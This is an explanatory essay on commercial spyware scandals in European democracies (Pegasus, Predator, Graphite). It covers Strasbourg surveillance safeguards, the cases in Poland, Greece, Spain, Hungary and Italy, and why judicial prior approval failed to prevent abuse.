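# What commercial spyware scandals in democracies reveal about safeguards on AI surveillance

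## What is commercial spyware, and what checks is a democracy meant to place on it?

Commercial spyware is software that a private company sells, usually to a state, and that secretly takes over a phone and copies its contents. The company that makes or sells it is called the vendor. Three products recur in the European scandals since 2017: Pegasus, from the Israeli firm NSO Group; Predator, from Intellexa, whose founder, Tal Dilian, once commanded an Israeli intelligence unit; and Graphite, from Paragon Solutions, which the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak helped found in 2019.

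Police forces and intelligence agencies want spyware because suspects now use encrypted apps, and an ordinary phone tap cannot read their messages. Much of this use is routine police work. Canada's federal police disclosed in 2022 that they had used spyware in 32 investigations since 2017, according to *Virtue or Vice* (2025), a study by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that examines infected phones. But researchers have also found traces of spyware on the phones of opposition politicians, journalists, lawyers and activists in Poland, Greece, Spain, Hungary and Italy. All five countries have courts, parliaments and watchdogs that are supposed to prevent such surveillance.

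### What it does on a phone

According to a leaked Intellexa sales brochure in Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025), Predator gives customers access to messages in encrypted apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, emails, photos, screenshots, the phone's location, contacts, call logs and stored passwords. Customers can also switch on the microphone and listen to the room. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that whoever watched the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis could also turn on his camera. Pegasus can collect text messages, locations and information from apps, and intercept calls, according to the European Parliament's research service, quoted in *Silent Intruders* (Noel, 2025).

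Graphite reportedly collects less data. It opens only the messaging apps, and the version Italy bought could not activate the microphone or camera, according to the news report *Italy admits hacking activists with Israeli spyware Paragon*. But most people now keep their private conversations in messaging apps, and Citizen Lab found that Graphite had got into two apps besides WhatsApp on one Italian activist's phone.

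Encryption does not protect against any of the three. An app with end-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone and unscrambles it on the recipient's, so nobody in between can read it, not even the company that runs the app. But spyware works on the phone itself, where the message is unscrambled so the recipient can read it.

A one-click attack succeeds only if the target opens a malicious link, while a zero-click attack requires no action from the target. This difference matters for safeguards because sending a link puts the attacker at risk of discovery. Amnesty International points out that a wary recipient may pass the link to forensic experts, who can trace the attempt. A zero-click attack gives the target no link to be suspicious of. WhatsApp discovered and blocked a zero-click attack that delivered Graphite, and on 31 January 2025 it warned the holders of about 90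 accounts that they had probably been targets. Caution would not have protected them, and without the warning few would have had any reason to check for an attack.

### Who operates it

A spyware vendor licenses its tool for a period rather than selling it outright, and keeps it working as phone makers close the security gaps it depends on. The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses* cites a price from court papers of up to $6.8 million for one year's use of a method of infecting phones through WhatsApp. The agency that buys the license picks the targets. NSO Group makes its customers promise to use its Pegasus spyware only against crime and terrorism and to report any misuse, and it reserves the right to suspend the service. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* also includes the option of ending a customer's access altogether.

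Accounts differ on how much of a spyware system the vendor runs. In WhatsApp's lawsuit over the hacking of 1,400 of its users, a former employee of an NSO affiliate testified that the customer only had to enter a phone number and press "Install". An NSO executive testified that the company set up and controlled the servers that installed Pegasus and delivered the stolen data. NSO's spokesman replied that only clients operate the system and that nobody at the company can see what it collects. The testimony was under oath, but it became public largely through WhatsApp's filings and concerned one route of infection. With Predator and Graphite, the collected data goes to servers on the customer's side, but staff of both vendors have had some access to customers' systems for maintenance. Intellexa, Predator's vendor, seems to have had access well beyond that.

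This arrangement gives a democracy two organisations to watch, one of which is usually a foreign company. The customer is not always a state. NSO says it sells only to government agencies, but ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* reports that the four people convicted over Predator in February 2026 included the owner of a private security firm that had bought the spyware.

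### Why it is not a wiretap

Most surveillance law developed around the telephone tap. An agency obtains a warrant, the telephone company connects the line, and the agency hears calls made from then until the warrant expires. Spyware differs from a telephone tap in two legally important ways.

Spyware can collect messages sent years before it infects a phone. Krzysztof Brejza was running the Polish opposition's election campaign when Pegasus infected his phone. Rijtano reports that, according to Brejza, the operators obtained 85,000 messages covering ten years of his private and professional life. A three-month limit on a warrant restricts how long an agency may listen, but it does not protect the messages already on the phone or the people who wrote to its owner in those years and were not suspected of anything.

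Spyware also bypasses the telephone company. If the company has to see a warrant before it connects the line, somebody outside the agency knows that the warrant exists. The European Court of Human Rights, which rules on complaints against the 46 states of the Council of Europe, called this requirement one of the important safeguards in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Russia, then still a member, had made its mobile operators install equipment that let the security services listen to any customer directly, without showing anyone a warrant. The judges called such a system "particularly prone to abuse". Spyware puts an agency in much the same position, one phone at a time, unless the vendor insists on seeing the approval.

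### The five checks

The Strasbourg standards come from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere only in accordance with the law, for a legitimate aim such as national security or the prevention of crime, and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". The court first applied these conditions to secret surveillance in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). Five Germans, including a judge and a prosecutor, had challenged a 1968 law, known as the G 10, that let ministers order the interception of post and telephone calls. The court ruled against them, accepting that terrorism and espionage could justify such powers, but only where "strictly necessary for safeguarding the democratic institutions" and with "adequate and effective guarantees against abuse". In *Zakharov*, 37 years later, it applied the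 same principles to Russia and found a violation. Together, the two judgments describe five checks that a state must have in place before, during and after the surveillance of any one person.

The first check is **a clear law**. It must let people know in what circumstances the police could tap their phones, though not when they will, since that would defeat the purpose. Zakharov repeats a minimum list from earlier cases: the kinds of offence that can justify surveillance, the categories of people it may cover, a time limit, rules for examining and storing what the agency collects, precautions for passing the material on, and rules for when it must be erased. Russian law failed in part because it also allowed interception over "events or activities" that endangered national, military, economic or ecological security. It didn't define them, which left the choice almost entirely to the services.

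**Prior approval** means that a judge, prosecutor or minister must authorise surveillance before it starts. The court prefers a judge, but in Klass it accepted a minister's order because a commission independent of the government supervised the minister and in practice usually gave its consent beforehand. Judge João Pinheiro Farinha agreed with the result but was uneasy about letting a politician decide whether there were grounds for suspicion. Zakharov sets stricter requirements. Whoever gives approval must be sufficiently independent of the executive, must be able to check that there is a reasonable suspicion against the person, and must name that person or a single set of premises. In urgent cases the police may start without approval, but a judge should be able to rule afterwards on whether the urgency was real. Russia required a judge's approval, and on paper judges had to give reasons.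 But court notes from several districts showed that the police often sent no supporting material, and that judges never asked for any and refused requests only for formal faults such as a missing signature.

The person who approves surveillance must also apply the test of necessity and proportionality, which requires that it be needed for a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim justifies. Suppose the police want to tap the phone of a man they suspect of picking pockets on a tram line. (Russian law allowed phone taps for pickpocketing, which the judges in Zakharov noted "with concern".) The tap is necessary only if less intrusive methods would fail, and two plainclothes officers on the tram would probably be enough. Even if the police have tried that and failed, the tap may still be disproportionate, because some stolen wallets hardly justify months of listening to his calls to his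 wife and doctor. If the police suspect him of planning a bombing, the tap passes the test, but copying ten years of his messages might not if listening to his calls from now on would be enough.

Amnesty International (2023) argued that Predator could not be independently audited or limited to the functions a given case required. If that is right, a judge who approves Predator approves every function it has. Italy's version of Graphite, which lacked microphone and camera access, suggests that a vendor can supply a narrower tool, though even that may copy years of messages. People who agree about the abuses still differ on whether spyware should be banned or regulated. EDRi's *Spyware and state abuse* (2025), a position paper from a European network of digital rights groups, concludes that only a full ban is compatible with human rights. Six months earlier, the Venice Commission, which advises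 the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had adopted a *Report on a rule of law and human rights compliant regulation of spyware* (2024), whose title implies that such regulation is possible.

**Inspection** is carried out by an oversight body, an institution outside the agency with the power to examine its work, both during surveillance and after it ends. In the German system in Klass, an official qualified to be a judge read the intercepted material first and destroyed whatever was irrelevant. The minister reported every month to the independent commission, which could make him stop the surveillance, and every six months to a board of five members of parliament, including members of the opposition. The judges in Zakharov said that an oversight body must be independent of those who carry out the surveillance, have access to all relevant documents, including secret ones, have the power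 to act on breaches, and be somewhat open to the public about its work. It also needs records. Russian rules prohibited interception equipment from logging its own use, and the judges concluded that inspectors could not discover unapproved taps. A modern audit log, which records who used the system, when, against whom and for what stated reason, solves this problem, provided that nobody can alter it.

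**Notification** means telling people, once it is safe, that they were under surveillance. The court has never required it in every case, because a threat may last for decades and notifying a suspect can expose an agent or a method. But the state should inform the person when it can do so without jeopardising the purpose of the surveillance. In Germany the independent commission had the last word on this, so the minister who ordered the surveillance did not make the final decision. A state can also do without notification if it offers a substitute. The court had accepted the British system, which notified nobody, because anyone who suspected interception could go to a special tribunal without having to prove it.

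The last check is **remedy**, which means the person must be able to complain to a body that can decide the matter and put it right. This right is limited while the surveillance is secret, and in Klass the judges accepted a remedy "as effective as can be" in the circumstances. Once notified, a German could ask a court to declare the surveillance unlawful, award damages or order the files destroyed. The Russian could complain to the official's superior, who had little independence, or ask for information about the tap if he could already show that there had been one. The Strasbourg court lets people challenge a surveillance law without proof that anyone used it against them, since otherwise a state that kept its surveillance perfectly secret could never be challenged.

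These checks depend on one another. The target cannot object when the surveillance is approved or while it runs, so the judge and the inspectors have to protect him. Afterwards, a court can help him only if he finds out. Unless the state tells him, a zero-click infection is harder for him to discover than a telephone tap.

These checks also assume that the authorities apply the law properly. The judges in Klass wrote that, without evidence to the contrary, they had to assume this of the authorities in a democratic Germany, and nobody had shown otherwise for the G 10. In the spyware cases, however, the government of the day had its own reasons to watch several of the targets, including a rival's campaign manager and a reporter working on an awkward story. Ministers may control the agency that asks for approval, and their party may hold the majority that appoints the inspectors. This raises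 the question of which checks still work when the government itself has a motive to spy.

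## What happened in Poland, Greece, Spain, Hungary and Italy?

Knowledge of the five scandals depends largely on how much each government has been willing to admit. Poland and Hungary have since changed governments, and the new governments are reviewing their predecessors' files. Italy and Spain admit to watching some of the people whose phones researchers examined but deny watching others. Greece denies ever buying the Predator spyware.

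### Poland

Poland bought Pegasus in 2017, when the Law and Justice party (PiS) was in power, and its agencies used it until 2022. After PiS lost office, the new justice minister reported that the agencies had used it against 578 people. Notes from Poland (2025), an English-language news site, reports that another minister in the new government said many of them were legitimate targets but some were people PiS found "inconvenient".

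The best-known target is Krzysztof Brejza, who managed the opposition's campaign in the 2019 parliamentary election. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau had requested the surveillance. Brejza told Rijtano that when the operators found nothing against him in his 85,000 messages, they altered some of his conversations, and state television broadcast the altered versions to discredit him. That is his account of their motives, but it points to a greater danger of forgery than a phone tap poses, because someone with ten years of a person's real messages needs to change only a few words. PiS won the election, and there is no way to tell how much the broadcasts contributed.

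Other targets came from the same side of politics. Donald Tusk, who became prime minister after PiS lost power, said in 2025 that the surveillance had also caught his wife and daughter. According to Smalley's *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (2026), Polish investigators said in October 2026 that they had evidence that NSO Group itself took data from opposition leaders and other victims and sent it to Israel. If the investigators are right, NSO's claim that nobody at the company can see what its clients collect is false.

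Zbigniew Ziobro, who was justice minister when Poland bought Pegasus, told a parliamentary commission in September 2025 that he was "proud" of his part in the purchase and would do it again. He said the state needed a way into the phones of people who posed a real threat, and that the agencies had used Pegasus on suspected criminals and terrorists. His example was Sławomir Nowak, a minister in an earlier Tusk government, who went on trial in 2024 on bribery charges, which he denies. Nowak may have been a legitimate target, but an agency that wanted to damage Tusk's party would also have had reason to pick him.

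Notes from Poland (2026) reports a narrower defence from two former agency heads. Maciej Materka, who led military counterintelligence from 2018 to 2022, says his service acted only with the decisions and court approvals the law required. Piotr Pogonowski says the Internal Security Agency always obeyed the law while he ran it.

The parliamentary commission disagreed. After hearing 77 witnesses, it concluded in October 2026 that both the purchase of Pegasus and its use against the PiS government's opponents were unlawful, as Gazeta.pl's *Komisja przyjęła raport końcowy ws. Pegasusa* reports. PiS politicians call the commission's report political revenge, according to naTemat's *Raport o Pegasusie i co dalej?*, and Ziobro had argued all along that the commission was illegal. Some of its members belong to the parties that PiS is accused of spying on, so its conclusions call for some care. But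 Ziobro's own testimony establishes that Poland bought Pegasus and used it in a case against a politician from the rival camp.

### Hungary

The firmest evidence about Hungary dates from 2021, when the Pegasus Project, an investigation by journalists in several countries, reported that Pegasus had been used against Hungarian journalists and other citizens. Independent analysts confirmed infections on some of their devices. Viktor Orbán's government later admitted buying Pegasus but insisted that it had used the spyware lawfully, according to *Шпионы против своих. Мадьяр обвинил правительство Орбана в слежке и шантаже* (Antipov, 2026).

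Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026, now makes much wider accusations. On 4 December 2026 he presented the findings of an internal review. Veridica's *Viktor Orban ar fi folosit serviciile secrete maghiare în scopuri politice* reports that he accused the Constitution Protection Office, the country's main intelligence agency, of watching critics and the opposition without justification and unlawfully gathering information on businesspeople, public figures and influencers. The review identified 40 cases that may have legal consequences, according to ta3's *Magyar odkryl podozrenia zo zneužívania tajných služieb počas Orbána* (2026), a Slovak television report. Magyar says that his own family was among the targets.

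So far the public has little evidence to check this. Two days before the press conference, Antipov noted that the government had disclosed neither the number of victims nor the tools used. The 40 cases may involve Pegasus, but the published description would fit informers, ordinary phone taps or physical surveillance just as well. Magyar has asked parliament to declassify the report.

An earlier accusation does concern commercial spyware. In March 2026, a few weeks before the election, Magyar said specialists had found traces of Candiru's spyware in Tisza's systems the year before. Candiru is an Israeli vendor whose product can infect Windows computers. Nobody has published technical proof, although Citizen Lab had earlier found signs that a customer in Hungary might be using Candiru's products.

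Direkt36, a Hungarian investigative outlet, reported separately that the government had used the intelligence service to spy on Tisza, according to DW's *Hungary's government accused of spying on opposition* (2026). Part of the evidence is a police case from July 2025 in which officers questioned two IT specialists linked to the party over an allegation of child abuse material. Police found no such material on the devices they had seized, but they did find signs of an attempt to break into Tisza's systems. Orbán's side rejected the accusation of political persecution and suggested that some of those involved had links to foreign intelligence services.

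### Italy

Italy's domestic and foreign intelligence agencies both had contracts for Graphite. In June 2025 Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees them, confirmed that the agencies had spied on activists from Mediterranea Saving Humans, a group that coordinates rescues of migrants at sea. The committee judged the surveillance lawful. The Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists' phones were infiltrated with spyware* (2025) reports that the surveillance began under Giuseppe Conte and continued under Mario Draghi and Giorgia Meloni, so no single party was solely responsible for it. Rijtano names Luca Casarini, Beppe Caccia and David Yambio as the activists targeted. They dispute the agencies' reasons for the surveillance.

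The government denies that its services unlawfully spied on journalists, but the evidence here is harder to reconcile with its account. Francesco Cancellato, editor-in-chief of the news site Fanpage, received one of WhatsApp's warnings in January 2025. In April his colleague Ciro Pellegrino, who leads the site's Naples coverage, received one from Apple. In 2024 a Fanpage journalist went undercover in the youth organisation of Meloni's party and recorded members singing fascist songs and giving fascist salutes.

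Copasir concluded that the services had not spied on Cancellato and suggested there was no proof Graphite had ever infected his phone. It did not investigate Pellegrino's case. Nine days later Citizen Lab confirmed "with high confidence" that somebody had used Graphite on Pellegrino, and said the same operator had targeted another European journalist, who asked to remain anonymous.

Paragon says it sells only to governments. If so, either an Italian agency spied on Pellegrino, a Naples editor, without Copasir learning of it, or a foreign government spied on him. Fanpage's undercover story gives people in Meloni's party a motive, but having a motive doesn't show that they acted on it.

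In November 2026, Sea-Watch, another sea rescue organisation, announced that forensic examiners had found seven spyware infections from May to August 2021 on the phone of its Italian spokeswoman, Giorgia Linardi (Globalist, *Giorgia Linardi di Sea-Watch spiata con uno spyware*, 2026). The software was apparently not the one used in the earlier cases against rescue activists (Biselli, *„Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie“*, 2026). Sea-Watch does not know who infected the phone.

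### Spain

Spain has two spyware scandals, one involving Catalan separatists and the other the Spanish government's own ministers.

In April 2022 Citizen Lab reported that at least 65 Catalans had been targeted or infected with Pegasus or Candiru between 2017 and 2020. They included every Catalan president since 2010, members of the European and Catalan parliaments, lawyers, and the leaders of the two largest pro-independence associations. Gonzalo Boye, the lawyer of the exiled former president Carles Puigdemont, faced at least 18 infection attempts in the first five months of 2020. Citizen Lab later found that the phone of another former president, Artur Mas, had been infected at least 32 times, beginning in 2015 while he was in office.

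These details come from Assemblea Nacional Catalana and UNPO's *Pegasus Submission* (2026), a complaint to United Nations experts. The Assemblea is one of the two associations, and two of its former presidents were targets, so its legal arguments are those of a party to the dispute. According to the submission, Spain's National Intelligence Centre, the CNI, has confirmed that it watched three of the Catalans with Supreme Court approval: Pere Aragonès, who later became Catalan president, and the Assemblea's former presidents Elisenda Paluzie and Jordi Sànchez. The CNI said it watched Aragonès because he was secretly coordinating the Committees for the Defence of the Republic, a network of pro-independence protest groups. For Paluzie, it cited her leadership of the Assemblea and her activities in support of independence.

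The CNI's admissions do not account for all the infections. The approvals for Paluzie and Sànchez do not mention spyware, and examiners dated the infections of Sànchez's phone to 2015 and 2017, years before any known court approval. Aragonès's experts say that Pegasus was on his phone at times the approval did not cover. The CNI denies watching several others, including the politicians Diana Riba, Josep Maria Jové and Jordi Solé. Spain told the United Nations in 2022 that all its surveillance had complied with domestic law. Even if that is true of the three operations the CNI admits, most of the 65 cases remain unexplained.

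Spain's government announced the other scandal itself in 2022, when it said that somebody had used Pegasus to spy on ministers. The alleged targets include the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and the ministers of defence, the interior and agriculture. Investigators do not know who did it. A Spanish judge reopened the inquiry in 2024 to compare technical traces with those from France, where President Emmanuel Macron and several of his ministers were also targets, according to DW's *Spain* (2024).

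### Greece

The Greek scandal began in March 2022, when the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis discovered that Predator had infected his phone and that the National Intelligence Service had also tapped it. Four months later Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the opposition party PASOK, learned that somebody had targeted his phone with Predator while he was a member of the European Parliament. Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026) describes both cases. Antonis Samaras, a former prime minister from the governing New Democracy party, was also a victim, according to Keep Talking Greece's *Former ND PM Samaras seeks full probe into Predator spyware surveillance* (2026).

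The Greek government has consistently denied buying or using Predator. The main evidence against that denial is that state wiretaps and Predator targeted some of the same people. The state and a private hacker could have targeted Koukakis independently, but that explanation becomes less likely with each additional person found to have been targeted by both.

The vendor's founder, Tal Dilian, has also contradicted the government. He stated in an Israeli court filing that he had sold Predator to the Greek authorities, according to a lawyer for the victims whose petition is described in *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (Carassava, 2026). Because he has been convicted, Dilian may have an interest in saying that his customer was a state. In June 2026 the Greek press also reported an agreement between Intellexa and the intelligence service, and opposition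 parties responded angrily (Ethnos, *Υποκλοπές*, 2026). The private security firm's part in the purchase would be consistent with either a private operation or a state that wanted to keep its name off the contract.

| Country | Tool | Known targets | Who has admitted use | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Pegasus, 2017–2022 | 578 people, including Krzysztof Brejza | Former justice minister Ziobro; the present government published the total | How many were political targets |
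| Hungary | Pegasus; Candiru alleged | Journalists and other citizens; Tisza alleged | Orbán's government admitted buying Pegasus and called its use lawful | The scale, and which tools the 40 cases involved |
| Italy | Graphite; another tool on one phone | Mediterranea activists, Fanpage journalists, Giorgia Linardi | The state, for the activists only | Who targeted the journalists and Linardi |
| Spain | Pegasus and Candiru | At least 65 Catalans; the prime minister and other ministers | The CNI confirms surveillance of three Catalans, but the approvals for two of them do not mention spyware | Who targeted the other Catalans and the ministers |
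| Greece | Predator, alongside ordinary wiretaps | Koukakis, Androulakis, Samaras and others | Nobody in government; Dilian reportedly says he sold it to the state | Who bought Predator and who chose the targets |

Outside Europe, similar reports have come from India, Israel and Mexico, which are also democracies. According to DW, Pegasus targets number more than 1,000 people in 50 countries.

### Why these cases give no rate of abuse

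The known cases cannot show what share of spyware operations are abusive, because they are only the ones that somebody discovered. If the share were one in a thousand, better training and a few prosecutions might be enough, while one in three would be a strong argument for a ban.

Abuses make up a larger share of known spyware infections than of all infections because of how infections are discovered. Journalists, activists and politicians know that Citizen Lab and Amnesty International examine phones, and some ask for help. A drug trafficker whose phone the police infected with a judge's permission has much less reason to do so. Lawful operations against criminals therefore hardly ever appear in the researchers' reports, however many there are.

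The same method also misses abuses. Philip Di Salvo, who studies surveillance at the University of St. Gallen, told the Reuters Institute that "we don't know what is happening until it's found out". The infections of Linardi's phone took about five years to come to light. Citizen Lab could not confirm an infection of Cancellato's Android phone, and said that the patchy logs on Android phones might be the reason. The examiners found only suspicious text messages on the Android phone of Arià Bayè, a board member of the Assemblea. Citizen Lab's count of 65 targeted Catalans is therefore a minimum.

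Examiners who can identify the spyware used in an attack often cannot identify the customer who used it. In July 2026 Citizen Lab reported in *Espionage Against the European Parliament* that someone had hacked Stelios Kouloglou with Pegasus while he sat on the PEGA committee, the European Parliament's inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware. NSO says that it sells only to governments, so a government was probably responsible, but there are many possible suspects. It could be a mistake to count such a case against the country where the victim lives.

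Poland comes closest to providing a real denominator because its figure of 578 includes both criminals and politicians. But outsiders do not know how many of the 578 were political targets. If 20 were, the rate would be about 3 percent, and if 200 were, about 35 percent. Either rate is compatible with "many" targets being legitimate. Publishing the names would help, but Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a member of the parliamentary commission, said that the commission had no legal basis for doing so and that many victims did not want to come forward, according to Gazeta.pl's *Kluzik-Rostkowska*.

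The officials' defence is just as hard to test. Ziobro says that Pegasus caught serious criminals, and some of the 578 very probably were. Judging how much it helped would require knowing how many of them were charged and convicted, and whether Pegasus supplied evidence that an ordinary search could not have.

A low error rate would be less reassuring than it sounds. Brejza was one of 578 people, or less than 0.2 percent. That would be an excellent error rate in routine police work, but he was running the campaign against the government whose agency was reading his messages.

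## Why did prior approval not stop the abuse?

Polish and Spanish officials have defended their surveillance by saying that judges approved it, and they are partly right. In May 2022 the head of Spain's National Intelligence Centre (CNI) told a parliamentary committee that the Supreme Court had approved the surveillance of 18 people in the Catalan independence movement. The agency has confirmed three of them by name. Polish courts allowed the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau (CBA) to watch Krzysztof Brejza, the opposition's campaign manager. Prior approval can stop an operation before anyone has read a message, but it did little in these cases.

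### How the four countries decide

*Wykonanie wyroku Europejskiego Trybunału Praw Człowieka w sprawie Pietrzak i Bychawska-Siniarska* (Czerniak, 2025), written for the Polish Ombudsman's office, describes Poland's approval procedure. The head of an agency such as the CBA sends a written request to the National Prosecutor, who is the first deputy of the Prosecutor General. If the National Prosecutor consents in writing, a single judge, usually at the Warsaw Regional Court, decides in a closed session. The prosecutor may attend, but nobody represents the target. The judge can allow up to three months of surveillance. Extensions can bring the total to 12 months, or to 18 on another reading of the statute. These limits apply to each agency separately, so a second agency with overlapping powers could start again on the same person. No public data show whether that happens.

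In Spain, the intelligence service (CNI) asks a Supreme Court judge for approval. In Greece, a prosecutor attached to the National Intelligence Service approved its national-security wiretaps, signing large numbers of orders without stating reasons. In Hungary, the justice minister can approve surveillance for national security without a court's involvement, as campaign groups told the news site IntelliNews.

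Approval can fail when the person who decides depends on the government, does not know which tool the agency will use, or hears only the agency's side. An agency can also bypass the procedure. These failures occurred across the four countries, and Poland had all of them.

### Deciders who depend on the government

The European Court of Human Rights had ruled against Hungary's surveillance system years before the Pegasus revelations. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), two members of a Hungarian watchdog organisation challenged a law that let the anti-terrorism police search homes and intercept communications with the justice minister's permission. The judges accepted that governments need modern technology against terrorism. But the law could reach practically anyone, and it did not require the police to show that surveillance was strictly necessary in each case. The judges reasoned that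 a minister, as a politician, is badly placed to assess strict necessity. They did not require a judge's approval in every case, because thorough judicial review afterwards could have made up for the minister's role, but Hungary had no such review.

Five years later, when journalists reported that Pegasus had been used against Hungarian citizens, a minister's signature was still enough to authorize surveillance. According to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly found Hungary's surveillance laws fundamentally flawed. After the 2022 election, Viktor Orbán moved supervision of all the intelligence agencies to the Prime Minister's Cabinet Office, whose head, Antal Rogán, also ran government communications. Péter Magyar's new government inherited these powers. In July 2026, the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Hungary's initial media reforms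 are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* listed independent judicial oversight of national-security surveillance among the reforms still to be made.

Poland's judges are independent of the government, but the prosecutors who screen surveillance requests first are not, because the Prosecutor General is also the justice minister. When Poland bought Pegasus, Zbigniew Ziobro held both posts, and his ministry passed money to the CBA for the purchase. His first deputy, Bogdan Święczkowski, had to consent to every CBA request. The chair of a committee in the Senat, Poland's upper house, said that the CBA's deputy head, Grzegorz Ocieczek, had asked for Brejza's surveillance and that Święczkowski had supported the request.

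Święczkowski had also helped to settle whether such surveillance was lawful. Magdalena Sroka, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, told parliament that the Polish police concluded in 2017 that the law gave them no basis for using a tool like Pegasus (Rzeczpospolita, *Komisja śledcza wskazała, kto ponosi polityczną odpowiedzialność za Pegasusa*, 2026). Święczkowski disagreed, arguing in a legal opinion that July that officers could intercept messages with such software if they met certain requirements (Monroy, *Pegasus scandal in Poland*, 2026). The inquiry regards this opinion as an important step towards a legal basis for Pegasus.

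The CBA could expect the prosecutor, the first of its two gatekeepers, to treat the software as lawful because he had already said it was, although his opinion did not bind a judge.

Under Poland's Anti-Terrorism Act, the head of the Internal Security Agency can order three months of surveillance of a foreign national suspected of terrorism, and needs court approval only to extend it. The European Court of Human Rights examined this law in *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska v. Poland* (2024), a complaint by a Warsaw lawyer and four people who worked for or advised campaign groups. The court objected that the agency head was approving the work of his own subordinates, under the supervision of a minister and a Prosecutor General who was also a minister. Although the law targets foreigners, it also exposes Poles who talk to them to surveillance.

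### Judges who do not know the tool

A Polish surveillance request must describe the suspected offence, identify the target, explain why other methods have failed or would not work, and state the purpose, length and type of surveillance. For the type, the agency only has to cite one of five headings in the statute: recording conversations, recording people in private places, reading correspondence, obtaining data from devices and computer systems, or opening parcels. A request to obtain data from a device could mean copying a folder from a laptop or taking over a phone with Pegasus.

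Czerniak concludes that judges therefore approved requests without knowing what they were allowing. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Czy Pegasus jest legalny?* (2026), one of them, Igor Tuleya, thinks he very likely approved Pegasus unknowingly and says he feels used. The same may have happened in Spain, where the approvals to surveil Elisenda Paluzie and Jordi Sànchez do not mention spyware. The judge may not have known about it, or he may only have written in general terms.

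Judges most need the missing information about what a spyware tool can do when they decide whether its use is proportionate. A judge who knows only the legal category of the surveillance cannot let an agency read a suspect's new messages while forbidding it to copy the old ones. Agencies have a fair reason to keep their methods from the public, since suspects who know the tool can avoid it. But Polish judges already handle classified files, and Czerniak argues that they should receive a description of what the tool can do.

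Polish lawyers still disagree about whether any judge could lawfully have approved Pegasus. In May 2023 the Court of Appeal in Wrocław threw out evidence that the CBA had probably gathered with it, holding that Polish law did not permit a tool with such powers over a device. The court acquitted one defendant and reduced another's sentence. Taracha criticises the ruling in *Program „Pegasus” to legalny środek techniczny stosowany w czasie kontroli operacyjnej*, arguing that Pegasus was lawful because the statutes, including the one governing the CBA, set no limits on technical means.

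The two sides interpret the same silence in opposite ways. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal came closer to a middle position in 2014, when it said the statute should preferably name the kinds of secret methods the state may use, though not the exact technology. The Supreme Court could settle the matter, but the judge preparing the case retired in October 2026, so the case has to start again.

### Judges who hear one side

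Knowing the tool would not have helped a judge much if the facts in the request were false. Rzeczpospolita quotes Sroka as saying that "manipulated facts" in the requests were meant to win the courts' consent. She said the inquiry had found no grounds for using Pegasus in the cases of Brejza, the judge Beata Morawiec, the prosecutor Ewa Wrzosek or Jacek Karnowski, a former mayor of Sopot. In October she had accused the former government of misleading the courts and using the system against judges, prosecutors, local officials and opposition politicians instead of spies and terrorists, according to Wirtualna Polska's *Ściśle tajna opinia ws. Pegasusa ujawniona* (2026).

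The former governing party rejects the inquiry's conclusions. But whether or not these four requests were false, the procedure gave a judge little chance of catching a false one. The agency chooses which documents the judge sees, and sends only those that justify surveillance. The prosecutor can see the whole file and so could find out, for example, that an informer had withdrawn an accusation, but the judge would know only if the agency mentioned it.

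The workload makes this worse. By Czerniak's count, the Warsaw Regional Court receives about 25 requests on an average day, weekends included. A judge who handled them all in an eight-hour day would have about 19 minutes for each. The law also requires judges to write reasons only when they refuse a request. Polish judges have said publicly that this makes approving easier, and that they sometimes approve a shorter period, such as one month, instead of refusing.

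UODO, the Polish data protection authority, considers approvals without reasons incompatible with European standards, but European courts are more lenient. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a judge may approve surveillance with a standard text, provided that anyone reading the request and the decision together can easily see why the judge approved it, and that the target can see the request afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights also accepts that a lack of individual reasons does not prove that the judge failed to examine the case.

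Poland does not meet the EU court's condition because it has no general duty to tell people they were under surveillance. In the Wrocław case, the head of the CBA twice refused to give even the criminal court the full reasons for the agency's surveillance requests. The appeal judges said that without those reasons they could not establish that the surveillance had been necessary or lawful, which was their other ground for rejecting the evidence.

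In *Pietrzak*, the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found three violations of the right to private life, one of them in the ordinary approval procedure that the CBA also used. The ruling concerned the law in general, and the applicants did not have to prove that anyone had watched them. According to the court's press release, *Right to respect for private life of applicants who complained* (2024), the main defect in the judges' role was that the law did not require them to confirm a reasonable suspicion, based on evidence, that the target had committed or was planning an offence. The court also objected to the vague limits on who could be watched and for how long, the weak protection for lawyers' conversations with clients, and the absence of notification or any later remedy.

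Some Polish reformers want to add a "privacy advocate", an independent lawyer who would argue against the request on the target's behalf. Such a lawyer might have asked why the state needed the phone of an opposition campaign manager during an election. But an advocate who read only the documents the agency selected would know no more than the judge, so Czerniak puts equal access to the documents first.

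### Surveillance without approval

Polish prosecutors allege that in one case CBA officers took emails, text messages and chats from a lawyer's phone without a court's consent, and only then sought approval to monitor him. Rzeczpospolita's *Zarzuty dla trzech osób z CBA ws. Pegasusa* (2026) reports the allegations against three current and former officers, who deny them. The officers allegedly obtained the approval, and several extensions, with requests that concealed the earlier search and claimed grounds that did not exist. They are also accused of using the lawyer's messages to justify surveillance of another person, again without revealing the source. If this is true, the officers misled both the National Prosecutor's office and the judges, whose approval made the earlier search look lawful.

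Spyware makes this easier than a telephone tap would, because no phone company has to see a warrant first.

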